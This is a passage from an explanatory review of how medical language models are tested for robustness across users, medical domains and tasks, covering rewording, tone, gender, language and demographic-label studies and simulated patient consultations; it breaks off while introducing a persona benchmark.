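# Robustness testing of medical language models across users, medical domains and tasks

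## What it means for a health chatbot to be robust

A health chatbot is a computer program that answers medical questions in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. Some are general assistants that get many medical questions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. Others are products that companies build for patients or clinics. Developers usually summarize how good such a model is by its average score on a fixed set of test questions. Robustness is a different property, the degree to which the model's performance holds when the conditions of use change, such as when a worried parent is asking instead of a doctor, or when the task is to explain a blood test instead of naming a disease.

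### Who asks, and for what

In July 2026, more than 300 million people a week brought health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The January figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing a symptom, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a form of triage (deciding how soon and where a patient should be seen). Use is more common among adults under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%),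 and among people with higher incomes (48%) than among those in the lowest income group (28%).

Conversation logs are more detailed than surveys. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 Copilot conversations from January 2026 by what the user wanted. About 40% were requests for general information, such as how a drug works. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and these were more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. The rest included questions about meal plans, stress, insurance, exam preparation and medical forms.

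The person typing is often not the patient. Among the Copilot questions about symptoms and conditions, one in seven was about somebody else, such as a child or an ageing parent. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 15,555 health conversations from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. Brazil and Pakistan had smaller gaps in the same direction, and India had none. A carer may not know how bad the pain is or what the patient took this morning, which can leave the model with less information.

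Physicians also use AI, mostly for other purposes. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 72% of physicians used AI in their practice. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

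These differences matter for testing because the harm a wrong answer does depends on who reads it. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* that a clinician can recognise and discard an implausible answer, while a layperson often cannot tell a confidently worded error from sound advice.

### Exams and conversations

The standard way to measure these models is with a benchmark, which McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) define in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* as a fixed dataset of tasks and a scoring procedure. Models are easy to compare this way because every model is tested on the same questions and scored by the same rules.

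The older kind of medical benchmark is the multiple-choice exam. The best-known example is MedQA, a 2021 set of questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A typical item is a vignette, a short written clinical case, followed by a question and a list of possible answers. Only one answer is correct, so a computer can mark thousands of items in seconds without human judgement.

An exam vignette is complete and written in tidy medical prose, and the options show which answers are possible. A person at home who types "chest feels weird since lunch" provides neither a complete case nor a list of options. McKinney and colleagues consider scores on such exams a useful early signal but increasingly inadequate evidence that a model is ready for clinical use, because the exams measure factual recall more than practical value and usually cover a single moment in what would really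 be a long process.

The newer kind of test gives the model a message or part of a conversation and collects its reply. Because no answer key can cover free text, physicians write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", and a grader, either a person or another language model, decides whether the reply meets each one. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 such conversations. Such tests are much closer to what users do, but they reintroduce human judgement, both in writing the criteria and in grading.

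Both kinds are limited by their fixed test inputs. A score on either reflects the model's answers to those exact words and doesn't show how it would have answered if the same patient with the same illness had used different ones.

### Robustness and its varieties

In machine learning, robustness generally means that a model's predictions stay consistent under distribution shift, that is, when the data it receives in use differ from the data its developers built and tested it on. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) starts from this definition and lists well over a dozen types of robustness. A handful of them are enough for health chatbots.

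Natural robustness is resistance to ordinary variation, such as typos, dialect or an unusual patient population. Adversarial robustness is resistance to manipulation, such as a message written to get around a chatbot's refusal to recommend prescription drugs. The boundary between them is unclear, since a patient who accidentally pastes in half a lab report can do as much harm as an attacker who does it deliberately. The distinction still affects test design. Adversarial tests often search for the small change to the text that does the most damage, and Xian and colleagues note that the resulting messages may not resemble anything a real person would send.

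A tester can also choose between average-case robustness, which is how well the model does across all the changed inputs, and worst-case robustness, which is how well it does on the worst of them. Two kinds of worst-case robustness come up often in medicine. Group robustness concerns the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups of people. Instance robustness concerns whether the model still gets a single patient's case right after a perturbation, which is a change that leaves the correct answer the same. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the model's recommendation.

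Behavioural robustness is consistency throughout an interaction. A chatbot without it might give sound advice in its first reply and abandon that advice by the sixth, after the user has objected a few times.

Robustness is different from accuracy. A chatbot that told every user to see a doctor within the week would never change its recommendation, so its flip rate would be zero, but its advice could be fatal for someone having a heart attack. It is easier to miss that a model's recommendations can change while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 vignettes right, and a tester then rewrites all 100 in a patient's own words. The model now gets 15 wrong that it had right, and 15 right that it had wrong. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the rewording changed at least 30 of its 100 recommendations.

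Good scores on several benchmarks are weak evidence of robustness because usually nobody knows how the datasets relate to one another. If all of them consist of well-edited exam cases, a model can do well on every one without being tested on a misspelled drug name. Xian and colleagues nevertheless found that such scores were the most common evidence of robustness among the more than 50 biomedical models they examined.

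Robustness tests also have to separate the effect of changing a message from randomness. A language model picks each next word, or piece of a word, partly by chance, so the same message can produce different answers. If 6 recommendations in 100 change when a tester resends identical messages, and 9 in 100 change when the tester adds typos, the typos account for about three of the nine. Without repeated runs, a flip rate is therefore hard to interpret. McKinney and colleagues recommend running every case repeatedly and holding fixed the settings that control randomness, such as the "temperature".

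Random variation in a model's answers can harm patients as well as complicate testing, because someone who asks about an emergency usually asks only once. A model that recognises the emergency in nine out of ten attempts has an average score of 90% on that case and a worst-case score of zero over the ten attempts.

### The grid of users, domains and tasks

Most of the important changes in conditions of use fall along three axes. The user type is the kind of person asking, such as a patient, carer, physician or community health worker. The domain is the area of medicine, such as cardiology or paediatrics. The task is the job the user wants done, such as triage or writing a note. Rajkomar and colleagues use a similar division to label benchmark questions, sorting 16 features under context (including who is asking and the patient's age group), topic and intent.

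Together the axes form a grid. One cell might be "parent, paediatrics, triage" and another "physician, cardiology, summarising research". Write *a(u,d,t)* for the model's average score in the cell for user type *u*, domain *d* and task *t*, and *w(u,d,t)* for the weight of that cell in the benchmark, with all the weights adding up to 1. The reported score is then

S = Σ w(u,d,t) × a(u,d,t)

where the sum runs over every cell. If each test item counts equally, a cell's weight is just the share of items that fall in it. The weights are therefore a fact about the benchmark, and the model has nothing to do with them.

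Two cells are enough to show the trouble. The numbers here are invented.

| Cell | Weight | Score in the cell | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult patient, general medicine, explaining a condition | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Parent, paediatrics, triage of a sick infant | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Whole benchmark | 1.00 | | 0.895 |

The model scores 89.5% even though it is wrong about most of the sick infants. Giving the two cells equal weight lowers the score to 67.5% for the same answers. Statisticians call the first calculation micro-averaging (every case counts equally) and the second macro-averaging (every category counts equally). McKinney and colleagues advise authors to say which one they used.

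The weights also affect what a developer has reason to fix. Raising the infant cell from 0.40 to 0.60 would add 2 points to the total, while raising the easy cell from 0.95 to 0.98 would add 2.7. A developer who only wants a higher total would therefore work on the explanations in the easy cell rather than the infant cases.

Safety is similarly uneven in real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, and counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst answer got 3 or less. Between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The share was 8–12% for general health information and 33–48% for questions about symptoms and conditions. The conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026, and many came from models that OpenAI has since replaced, so these are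 not error rates for today's ChatGPT. A language model also did the rating, so the numbers measure risk, not injuries. But the share was about four times higher for questions about symptoms and conditions, so an overall figure of "about one in five" is not much use to a person with a symptom.

The results look worse again when counted by person. In every country, more than half of users had received at least one high-risk answer. People who ask more often have more chances to get one.

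Publishing a score for every cell is impractical, mostly because there are so many cells. Four user types, 20 domains and seven tasks make 560 cells, so 5,000 test conversations spread evenly would leave about nine in each, and one lucky answer would move a cell's score by about 11 points. Someone has to choose which cells get enough cases for a reliable result. Rajkomar and colleagues complain that benchmark authors rarely even describe what they included, and compare this to publishing a clinical trial without saying which patients were eligible.

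### When the answer should change

Every robustness test of a health chatbot checks that its answer stays the same when only irrelevant details change, that it changes when relevant facts change, or both.

If a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour, the model should give the same advice on urgency whether or not he spells "tight" correctly, because his spelling doesn't affect how urgently he needs help. If a young athlete describes a tight chest that appears only when pressing on a bruised rib, the advice probably should differ. A model can keep its advice the same by ignoring most of what users tell it, so a low flip rate means little until the tester has also checked that the advice changes when it should.

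Medical educators already have a tool for the second requirement, the script concordance test. Test-takers read an uncertain case, receive a new piece of information, and say how it should change their judgement. McKinney and colleagues list the test among methods for assessing reasoning in language models.

Decent advice can become dangerous when a chatbot is missing a relevant fact about the user. Fasting, for example, is low-risk for most healthy adults but a serious risk for someone with an eating disorder. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested for this by having Gemini rescore ChatGPT's answers with a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four of the conversations that had been rated safe in isolation were now rated unsafe. Fitness advice went from being among the safest categories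 to being among the riskiest. Some of the rise may come from Gemini grading more strictly whenever it sees a list of illnesses, but the fitness result is what one would expect if the missing facts mattered.

The hard part is deciding which details are relevant, which takes medical judgment in each case. A patient's sex doesn't affect the care of a small cut on the finger, but it matters a great deal when the patient has sudden pain low in the abdomen. A woman of childbearing age with that pain could have an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. A tester who swapped "man" for "woman" in the abdominal pain case and counted every changed answer as a failure would penalize the model for responding correctly to a relevant detail.

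## Rewriting the same patient message: wording, tone, gender and language

The simplest robustness test is to give a model two versions of the same patient's message and compare its answers. The versions should differ only in ways that don't matter medically, which can be hard to arrange, as the abdominal pain case shows.

### How a perturbation test works

In a post on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes ache after she sneezes and asks whether she should worry. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses posts like this one to compare five models with physicians.

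The researchers first had to choose cases that would remain valid after the planned change. Before swapping a patient's gender, they used a keyword list to remove any case that mentioned pregnancy, sex organs, hormones or conditions such as endometriosis. The list also includes "thyroid" and "ultrasound", so it removes many cases unnecessarily. It would still keep some unsuitable cases, such as a woman with sudden lower abdominal pain who never mentions pregnancy.

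The researchers then used instructions and worked examples to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite the cases. It produced up to four new versions of each. One switched the patient's gender and another removed it. A "colourful" version added words such as "really" and "very", and an "uncertain" version added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". The rewrites don't always sound like a person wrote them. In the worked example for the colourful tone, the woman with the aching arms writes "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?"

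After a message is rewritten, someone has to check that the medical facts haven't changed. The easy way is to have a computer score how similar the two texts are, but *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) points out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score. Better checks exist, and how much one can trust the results depends heavily on them.

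The tester then runs both versions several times to allow for chance. Gourabathina and colleagues ran each version three times and took the majority answer. This removes some of the random variation but also hides it, since a two-to-one split is recorded the same way as a unanimous answer.

Last, the tester compares the answers, and the result depends on which part of the answer they compare. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, gave three open models six invented emergencies and changed only the instructions around them, for example to make them more polite or urgent. The models had to assign probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving oxygen or moving the patient to intensive care. In every setting, the probabilities for actions shifted more than those for diagnoses, so a tester who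 recorded only diagnoses would have missed much of the change. By the final stage of the cases, the model's top action differed from its top action under neutral instructions in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and setting. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each comparison was between two single runs. Harada also measured only stability, so the study doesn't show which actions were right.

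### Flip rate and accuracy drop

There are two common ways to summarise the comparison. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, define them roughly as follows, where *f(p)* is the model's answer to the original message *p*, and *f(p′)* is its answer to the rewritten one:

Accuracy drop = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the rewrites

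Flip rate = number of cases where *f(p)* ≠ *f(p′)* ÷ number of cases

If ten answers out of 100 go from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, accuracy drops by only 2 points, but at least 18 answers have changed. It is "at least" because a model can also swap one wrong answer for another, which adds to the flip rate and leaves accuracy alone. (With yes-or-no questions there is only one wrong answer, so the flip rate would be exactly 18%.)

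Models that change their answers equally often can lose different amounts of accuracy. When Zhao and Yang put false health claims in front of questions, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 nano, both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 nano lost 8.

A triage test should count under-triage and over-triage separately, because neither number distinguishes between them. Ten right-to-wrong changes could be ten people sent to hospital unnecessarily or ten people told to stay home with a heart attack.

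### Tone and gender

Gourabathina and colleagues, in a study published in September 2026, started with 1,954 cases from four collections: the AskDocs posts, invented cancer cases with patients' messages to their doctors (OncQA), script concordance tests, and exam questions, many of them on skin disease. The rewrites brought the total to 6,232 scenarios. They varied the tone only in AskDocs and OncQA, because the other two collections contain no messages in a patient's voice.

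For each scenario, the models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, should come in to be seen, and needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians, averaging 12 years' experience, answered the same questions for a subset of the scenarios, producing 7,356 annotations. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer of three physicians on the original version was treated as correct.

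GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original messages, and the physicians scored 90.5%. When the messages were rewritten in a colourful tone, GPT-4o's score dropped by 10.1 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, dropped by 15.9. The table gives averages over the three questions. Its last column covers only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite.

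| | Accuracy on originals | Change, gender rewrites | Change, tone rewrites | Change, all rewrites, physicians' majority unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −2.2 | −5.7 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.4 | −10.9 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −10.4 | −18.5 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −2.2 | −8.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −15.0 | −15.4 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.3 | −2.4 | −1.3 |

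The tone column slightly exaggerates the drops because it compares rewritten patient messages with all the originals, including exam questions, on which most of the models scored higher. On the patient messages alone, GPT-4o still fell from about 90% to about 80% under the colourful tone, while the physicians fell from about 89% to about 84%. Some of the physicians' drop comes from the scoring. On the originals, each physician was scored against a majority that included their own vote, which raised their scores, but they didn't have this advantage on the rewrites.

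Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. For GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, changing the patient's gender was less of a problem than changing the tone. Most models' accuracy did not differ significantly between female and male patients. The exception was MedGemma, a medical model from Google, which was less accurate for women when deciding whether the patient should come in.

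MedGemma was also the most stable model in the study, and the least accurate. A program that always gave the most common answer to each question would never change its answers and would score about 84% to 86%, higher than MedGemma scored on the original messages. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of "yes" and "no" cases a model gets right. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.5, while MedGemma averaged 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.90. Llama is weaker than its 89.7% suggests, with a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.7. That score hardly moved under the tone rewrites, partly because it was already low.

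All five models are old, so these numbers shouldn't be read as the error rates of current chatbots. GPT-4o scored best on clean text but was far from the most stable, and that finding is more likely to last.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same people, compared four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) with 36 medical students, using 800 versions of clinical cases. The models changed their recommendations more than the students did when gender or style changed, but the students changed theirs more when an AI had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. In those cases, the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home.

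That second result may show a weakness in the models. A summary may leave out or play down clinical details, and if it does, the models should have responded as the students did. However, the students agreed with one another only moderately, so they are a weak standard for judging the models. The physicians in the 2026 study agreed much more closely.

### Whether a rewrite changes the meaning

The main objection to these tests is that doctors use tone as information. A patient who writes that their chest "really hurts" may be in more pain than one who writes that it "hurts", and "I think I fainted" is weaker evidence than "I fainted". If a rewrite adds words like these, perhaps the model should answer differently.

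Two cases in *Sense and Sensitivity* show how hard it is to judge whether rewording a message should change a model's advice. In one, a cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. The uncertain rewrite changed this to "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect of treatment. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit or any tests. The physicians who read that version still wanted the patient seen and tested, although "some difficulty" could be read as a milder symptom. In the other case, a person had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. Adding similar hedges made all five models recommend a test or referral that they hadn't recommended before and that the physicians thought unnecessary. It is hard to see how the hedging could clinically justify both changes.

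Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite. This removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the question. Some of those rewrites may have changed the meaning, but a different group of three physicians read each version, and two groups might have disagreed even about identical text. The study didn't have a second group read the originals, which would have shown how much of this was ordinary disagreement.

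On the remaining cases, GPT-4o's average loss over all four rewrites fell from about 7 points to 3.6, though part of that improvement comes from a fairer baseline. Qwen's fell from about 14 to 13, and DeepSeek's from about 15 to 14. So the objection might explain up to half of GPT-4o's apparent sensitivity and very little of Qwen's or DeepSeek's. The physicians' stability in this analysis isn't a finding, because the researchers selected the cases for it.

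Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged majority doesn't prove that two messages mean the same thing. A physician might want the patient seen tonight after one message and next week after the other, yet answer yes both times when asked whether the patient should be seen.

The other reply is to have clinicians check the rewrites. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), for instance, a clinician rated the plausibility of 60 rewrites in a patient's voice and gave 53 of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. But a rewrite can be plausible without being equivalent to the original message. Alkaeed and colleagues aimed for equivalence, which is a stricter standard.

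In one study, GPT-4o mini reworded each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, or turning active sentences into passive ones. Three entailment models, which judge whether one statement follows from another, then checked the rewrites. A rewrite passed only if at least two of the models judged that it followed from the original and the original followed from it. Of 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed. Two language models and a licensed clinician then independently reviewed those, and 1,761 remained.

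This is the most careful checking in any of these studies, although only one clinician did the final check. The study does not address the hardest part of the objection, because none of its ten kinds of rewording makes a patient sound more upset or less sure. It does show that models change their answers even when the meaning has almost certainly stayed the same.

### Ten rewordings of the same question

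Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These are small models, of the sort a hospital could run on its own computers. They used three measures:

- Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS) is the share of a question's rewrites that change the model's answer, averaged over all questions. It is a flip rate for cases that have several rewrites each.
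- Confidence variation (ΔC) is the average change, up or down, in the probability the model gives to its chosen answer.
- Worst-case instability (WCI) is the share of questions where the model gets at least one version right and at least one version wrong.

If one of a question's eight rewrites changes the model's answer from right to wrong, the question has an MVS of 1/8, or 0.125, but counts fully towards the WCI.

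The average MVS ranged from 0.07 to 0.17, depending on the model and the set of questions, and the WCI from 15% to 37%. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer on only 7% of rewrites in one set, but for 20% of the questions at least one rewrite changed whether the answer was correct. The WCI better reflects a patient's situation, because a patient doesn't know which wording will lead to a wrong answer. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly from the model, so the same text always gave the same answer and the changes were not random noise.

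WCI has the same problem as the MedGemma result, because a model that gets every version of a question wrong counts as perfectly stable. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest WCI on the MedQA questions, 15%, but answered only 29% of them correctly. Guessing among five options would get 20%.

The models' confidence did not help much in identifying which answers were likely to change. It usually shifted by only 0.04 to 0.09, and models whose answers changed more often didn't reliably show larger shifts. Qwen2.5-3B answered about 40% of the MedQA questions correctly, but its average confidence was 0.90.

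The most damaging rewordings included changing how the question was framed and replacing clinical language with everyday language. Abbreviations and passive sentences mattered less.

The main tests used compressed versions of the models, which need less memory. When the researchers ran Llama 3.1-8B uncompressed, its WCI on the first set of questions was 12% instead of 20%. Compression made most of the models somewhat less stable, but Qwen2.5-7B was more stable on MedQA when compressed. A robustness score therefore applies to the exact version tested, and a compressed version of the same model may need its own test.

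### Everyday words, false claims and typing errors

Replacing medical terms with everyday ones lowered scores very little in Zhao and Yang's tests. The 300 test items were research questions, exam questions, and tweets that the model had to sort by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. The average drop across four small models was 1.4 points, and GPT-4.1 nano's score did not fall.

Two differences in method may explain why Alkaeed and colleagues found everyday language among the most disruptive changes, while Zhao and Yang found that it lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Alkaeed and colleagues counted every changed answer, whereas Zhao and Yang measured accuracy, so answers that became correct offset answers that became wrong. Zhao and Yang's rewrites were also milder, swapping individual terms using a dictionary of consumer health vocabulary and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. Even these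 swaps sometimes went wrong. In one exam question, the swap replaced the names of blood tests, including prothrombin time, and two of the four models then chose the wrong option, possibly because they could no longer match the question to the answers.

False claims did more harm. When Zhao and Yang started each item with a piece of health misinformation and a note that evidence did not support it, the models lost 7.2 points on average, ranging from 2.4 for Llama 3.1-8B to 12.4 for Mistral-7B. Even an irrelevant claim could change answers. After a claim about who gets intensive care, three of the four models changed a correct "yes" to "maybe" on a question about sex differences in lung cancer survival.

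The test is relevant because people do bring things they have read to chatbots. But it is small, with 300 items per model, and Mistral is the only model whose margins of error before and after the change don't overlap. Because the models could only choose a label, the test also couldn't measure whether they would correct a false claim, as a good health chatbot should.

Typing errors appear to be the least serious of these problems. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older biomedical model. They added typos, swapped words for ones that sound the same ("heel" for "heal"), or deleted words, each at three levels of severity. The score improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons, fell by between 5% and 50% in 104, and fell by more than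 half in the other 15.

The same result also means that 44% of the comparisons showed a noticeable loss. But the harshest levels were extreme, with typos at a rate of 50% of characters, and hardly anyone types like that. Deleting words did the most damage, as expected, since it can remove the symptom itself. For example, "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, no longer describes a symptom without the word "icterus". A model that does worse after losing a symptom isn't fragile in the sense that matters here. The tasks also differed from giving advice: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts and answering questions about a clinical note.

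Earlier work found similar results for mild errors. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4's score on medical questions stayed the same after three characters were altered. It also cites research on misspelled drug names, where a small error can lead to a prescribing mistake or a missed interaction. Because a typo in a word like "headache" rarely matters, averaging results over randomly placed typos would mostly hide the effect of one that turns a drug's name into another's.

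### Other languages

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a benchmark of 28,800 items in 15 languages. The benchmark is based mostly on MedlinePlus, a US government health site with professional translations, and has the same number of items for each task in every language. It groups the languages by how much text exists for training models. The top group includes English, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, and the bottom group includes Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

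In one robustness test, Ghosh and colleagues told models that a risk factor, such as a family history of disease, didn't apply. This shouldn't change the answer, so they scored how similar the answers were with and without the statement, with 1 meaning the same. GPT-4o mini scored 0.78 in the top group of languages and 0.74 in the bottom group. Scores fell from 0.72 to 0.61 for OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, and from 0.63 to 0.53 for Phi-4-mini, a small general model. All 13 models were less consistent in the bottom group.

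Other tests added misspelled medical terms, a mix of languages, confusing abbreviations or irrelevant medical text. Small models performed worst, and GPT-4o mini was among the best.

The effect on patients is uncertain because the scores measure how similar two texts are. As the chest pain example shows, similar texts can say opposite things, so a fall from 0.78 to 0.74 might mean slightly different phrasing or occasionally different advice. The test also compares two answers in the same language, so a model could consistently give Somali speakers worse advice than English speakers and still get a good consistency score.

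On the same benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues also told the models to say when they were unsure, and measured how often they did so instead of giving a wrong answer. Phi-4-mini's rate was 91% in the middle group of languages, which includes Russian and Bengali, but 25% in the bottom group. Testing it only in widely used languages would have missed this drop.

### Race, income and housing

Another type of test leaves the case unchanged and adds a label, such as the patient's race or income. The best-known example appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). They presented each case in 32 versions with the same clinical facts and collected more than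 1.7 million answers.

According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than patients in the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients. The pattern appeared in all nine models.

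The objection about meaning also applies here, but more to some labels than others. Homelessness is arguably clinically relevant, since it affects where a patient can recover and is associated with higher rates of mental illness. It is much harder to argue that a rich person needs a scan more than a poor person with the same symptoms. The income result is therefore the clearest evidence of bias, even though the mental health numbers are more striking.

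*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same kind of test to OpenEvidence, a chatbot that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily, and found similar disparities. Across 100 cases and 20 labels, its advice on triage, diagnostic tests and treatment was consistent. But it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of answers about homeless patients, compared with 9% when the case had no label. For Black transgender women the figure was 47%. A test of triage alone would have missed these differences. Homelessness may justify more screening, but an increase this large still needs an explanation.

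Newer general models still respond to such labels, but to very different degrees. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested models on dental X-rays. Adding demographic details changed the treatment plan in 9.0% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Claude changed its diagnosis most often, in 14.1% of comparisons, so there is no single ranking from most to least robust. GPT-5.4 and Claude hardly changed their assessments of urgency. All these percentages include any changes caused by random variation between runs.

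Averages can also be informative here because they show which group is rated less urgent, while a flip rate shows only how often changing the label changes the rating. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* changed only race and sex in emergency cases and compared the average urgency each model assigned, where 1 is the most urgent level. Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model, rated American Indian men as less urgent than Asian men, with averages of 2.80 and 2.50. Llama 3.1-70B rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.46 and 2.47.

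### Whether medical training helps

Developers often fine-tune a general model by training it further on medical text. This might make the model less sensitive to wording, because it could learn that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing.

The evidence that medical models are more stable than general ones is poor. Alkaeed and colleagues compared medical models with general models of the same family and similar size, and most of the differences in stability were small and not statistically significant. The medical version of Qwen3-8B was more accurate on MedQA than the general version (72% against 56%) but less stable (a WCI of 37% against 32%). On the other set of questions, it had the lowest WCI of all 16 models, at 18%.

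In CLINIC, the medical models were less consistent than the large general ones and made up more facts. But they coped well with deliberately added noise, especially in widely used languages. MedGemma, which was stable as described above, had the lowest accuracy in its study.

Fine-tuning can teach a model more medicine, but none of these studies gives developers reason to assume that it also makes answers depend less on wording. Alkaeed and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters, so the comparison might turn out differently for larger ones.

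## Conversations with simulated patients

Rewriting a message tests how a model reacts to one piece of text. In a consultation, the model also has to gather information, so the result depends on what it asks and how much the patient is willing to say. Experiments with real patients are slow, and staging a real emergency would be unethical, so researchers often use a simulated patient, a second language model playing the role. They give it a fixed set of medical facts and a persona, which is the manner, knowledge and attitude it should adopt. They can run the same case with several personas, so a difference in scores can't come from one patient having a harder illness.

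### How a simulated consultation works

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 written diagnostic cases into consultations. For example, the hidden record of a 55-year-old man with emphysema shows that he has been short of breath for a few years, gets breathless after a few steps, has a dry cough and swollen legs, and smokes a pack and a half of cigarettes a day. GPT-4o copied such facts from the original cases into a 24-field form, and three resident physicians corrected the results.

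The model playing the doctor sees only a short chart note with the examination findings, in this case a chest X-ray and some wheezing, and has to ask for everything else. The simulated patient sees the record without the diagnosis. It is told to use only those facts, to say it isn't sure about anything missing, and to mention only what the doctor asks about. The doctor can give a diagnosis at any point and must give one after 20 turns. A grader then compares that diagnosis with the one in the record. Other tests score the doctor's questions or advice instead.

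Suppose two personas play this man (the details here are invented). The first has little schooling and doesn't volunteer much. He says he gets out of breath. When the doctor asks about "risk factors for pulmonary disease", he doesn't know what that means and doesn't think to mention cigarettes. But if the doctor asks whether he smokes, he says how much. A model that doesn't ask plain, specific questions may therefore miss the most useful clue in his history.

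The second persona distrusts the doctor and asks for reasons. He mentions the smoking early, but when the doctor asks about his legs, he wants to know what they have to do with his breathing. The model should explain that swollen legs can be a sign of heart strain and say how sure it is. It could fail by explaining this badly or by dropping the question to keep him happy.

### Patients who volunteer little

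*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of patient and three others in October 2026. Its health part has 200 cases, with an average of 27 patient facts and 13 things the doctor should ask about or do. In 25 cases, the person typing is a carer. Each case runs once with each of the five personas and once with a neutral, cooperative user, for a total of 1,200 planned conversations per model. The 20 models include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

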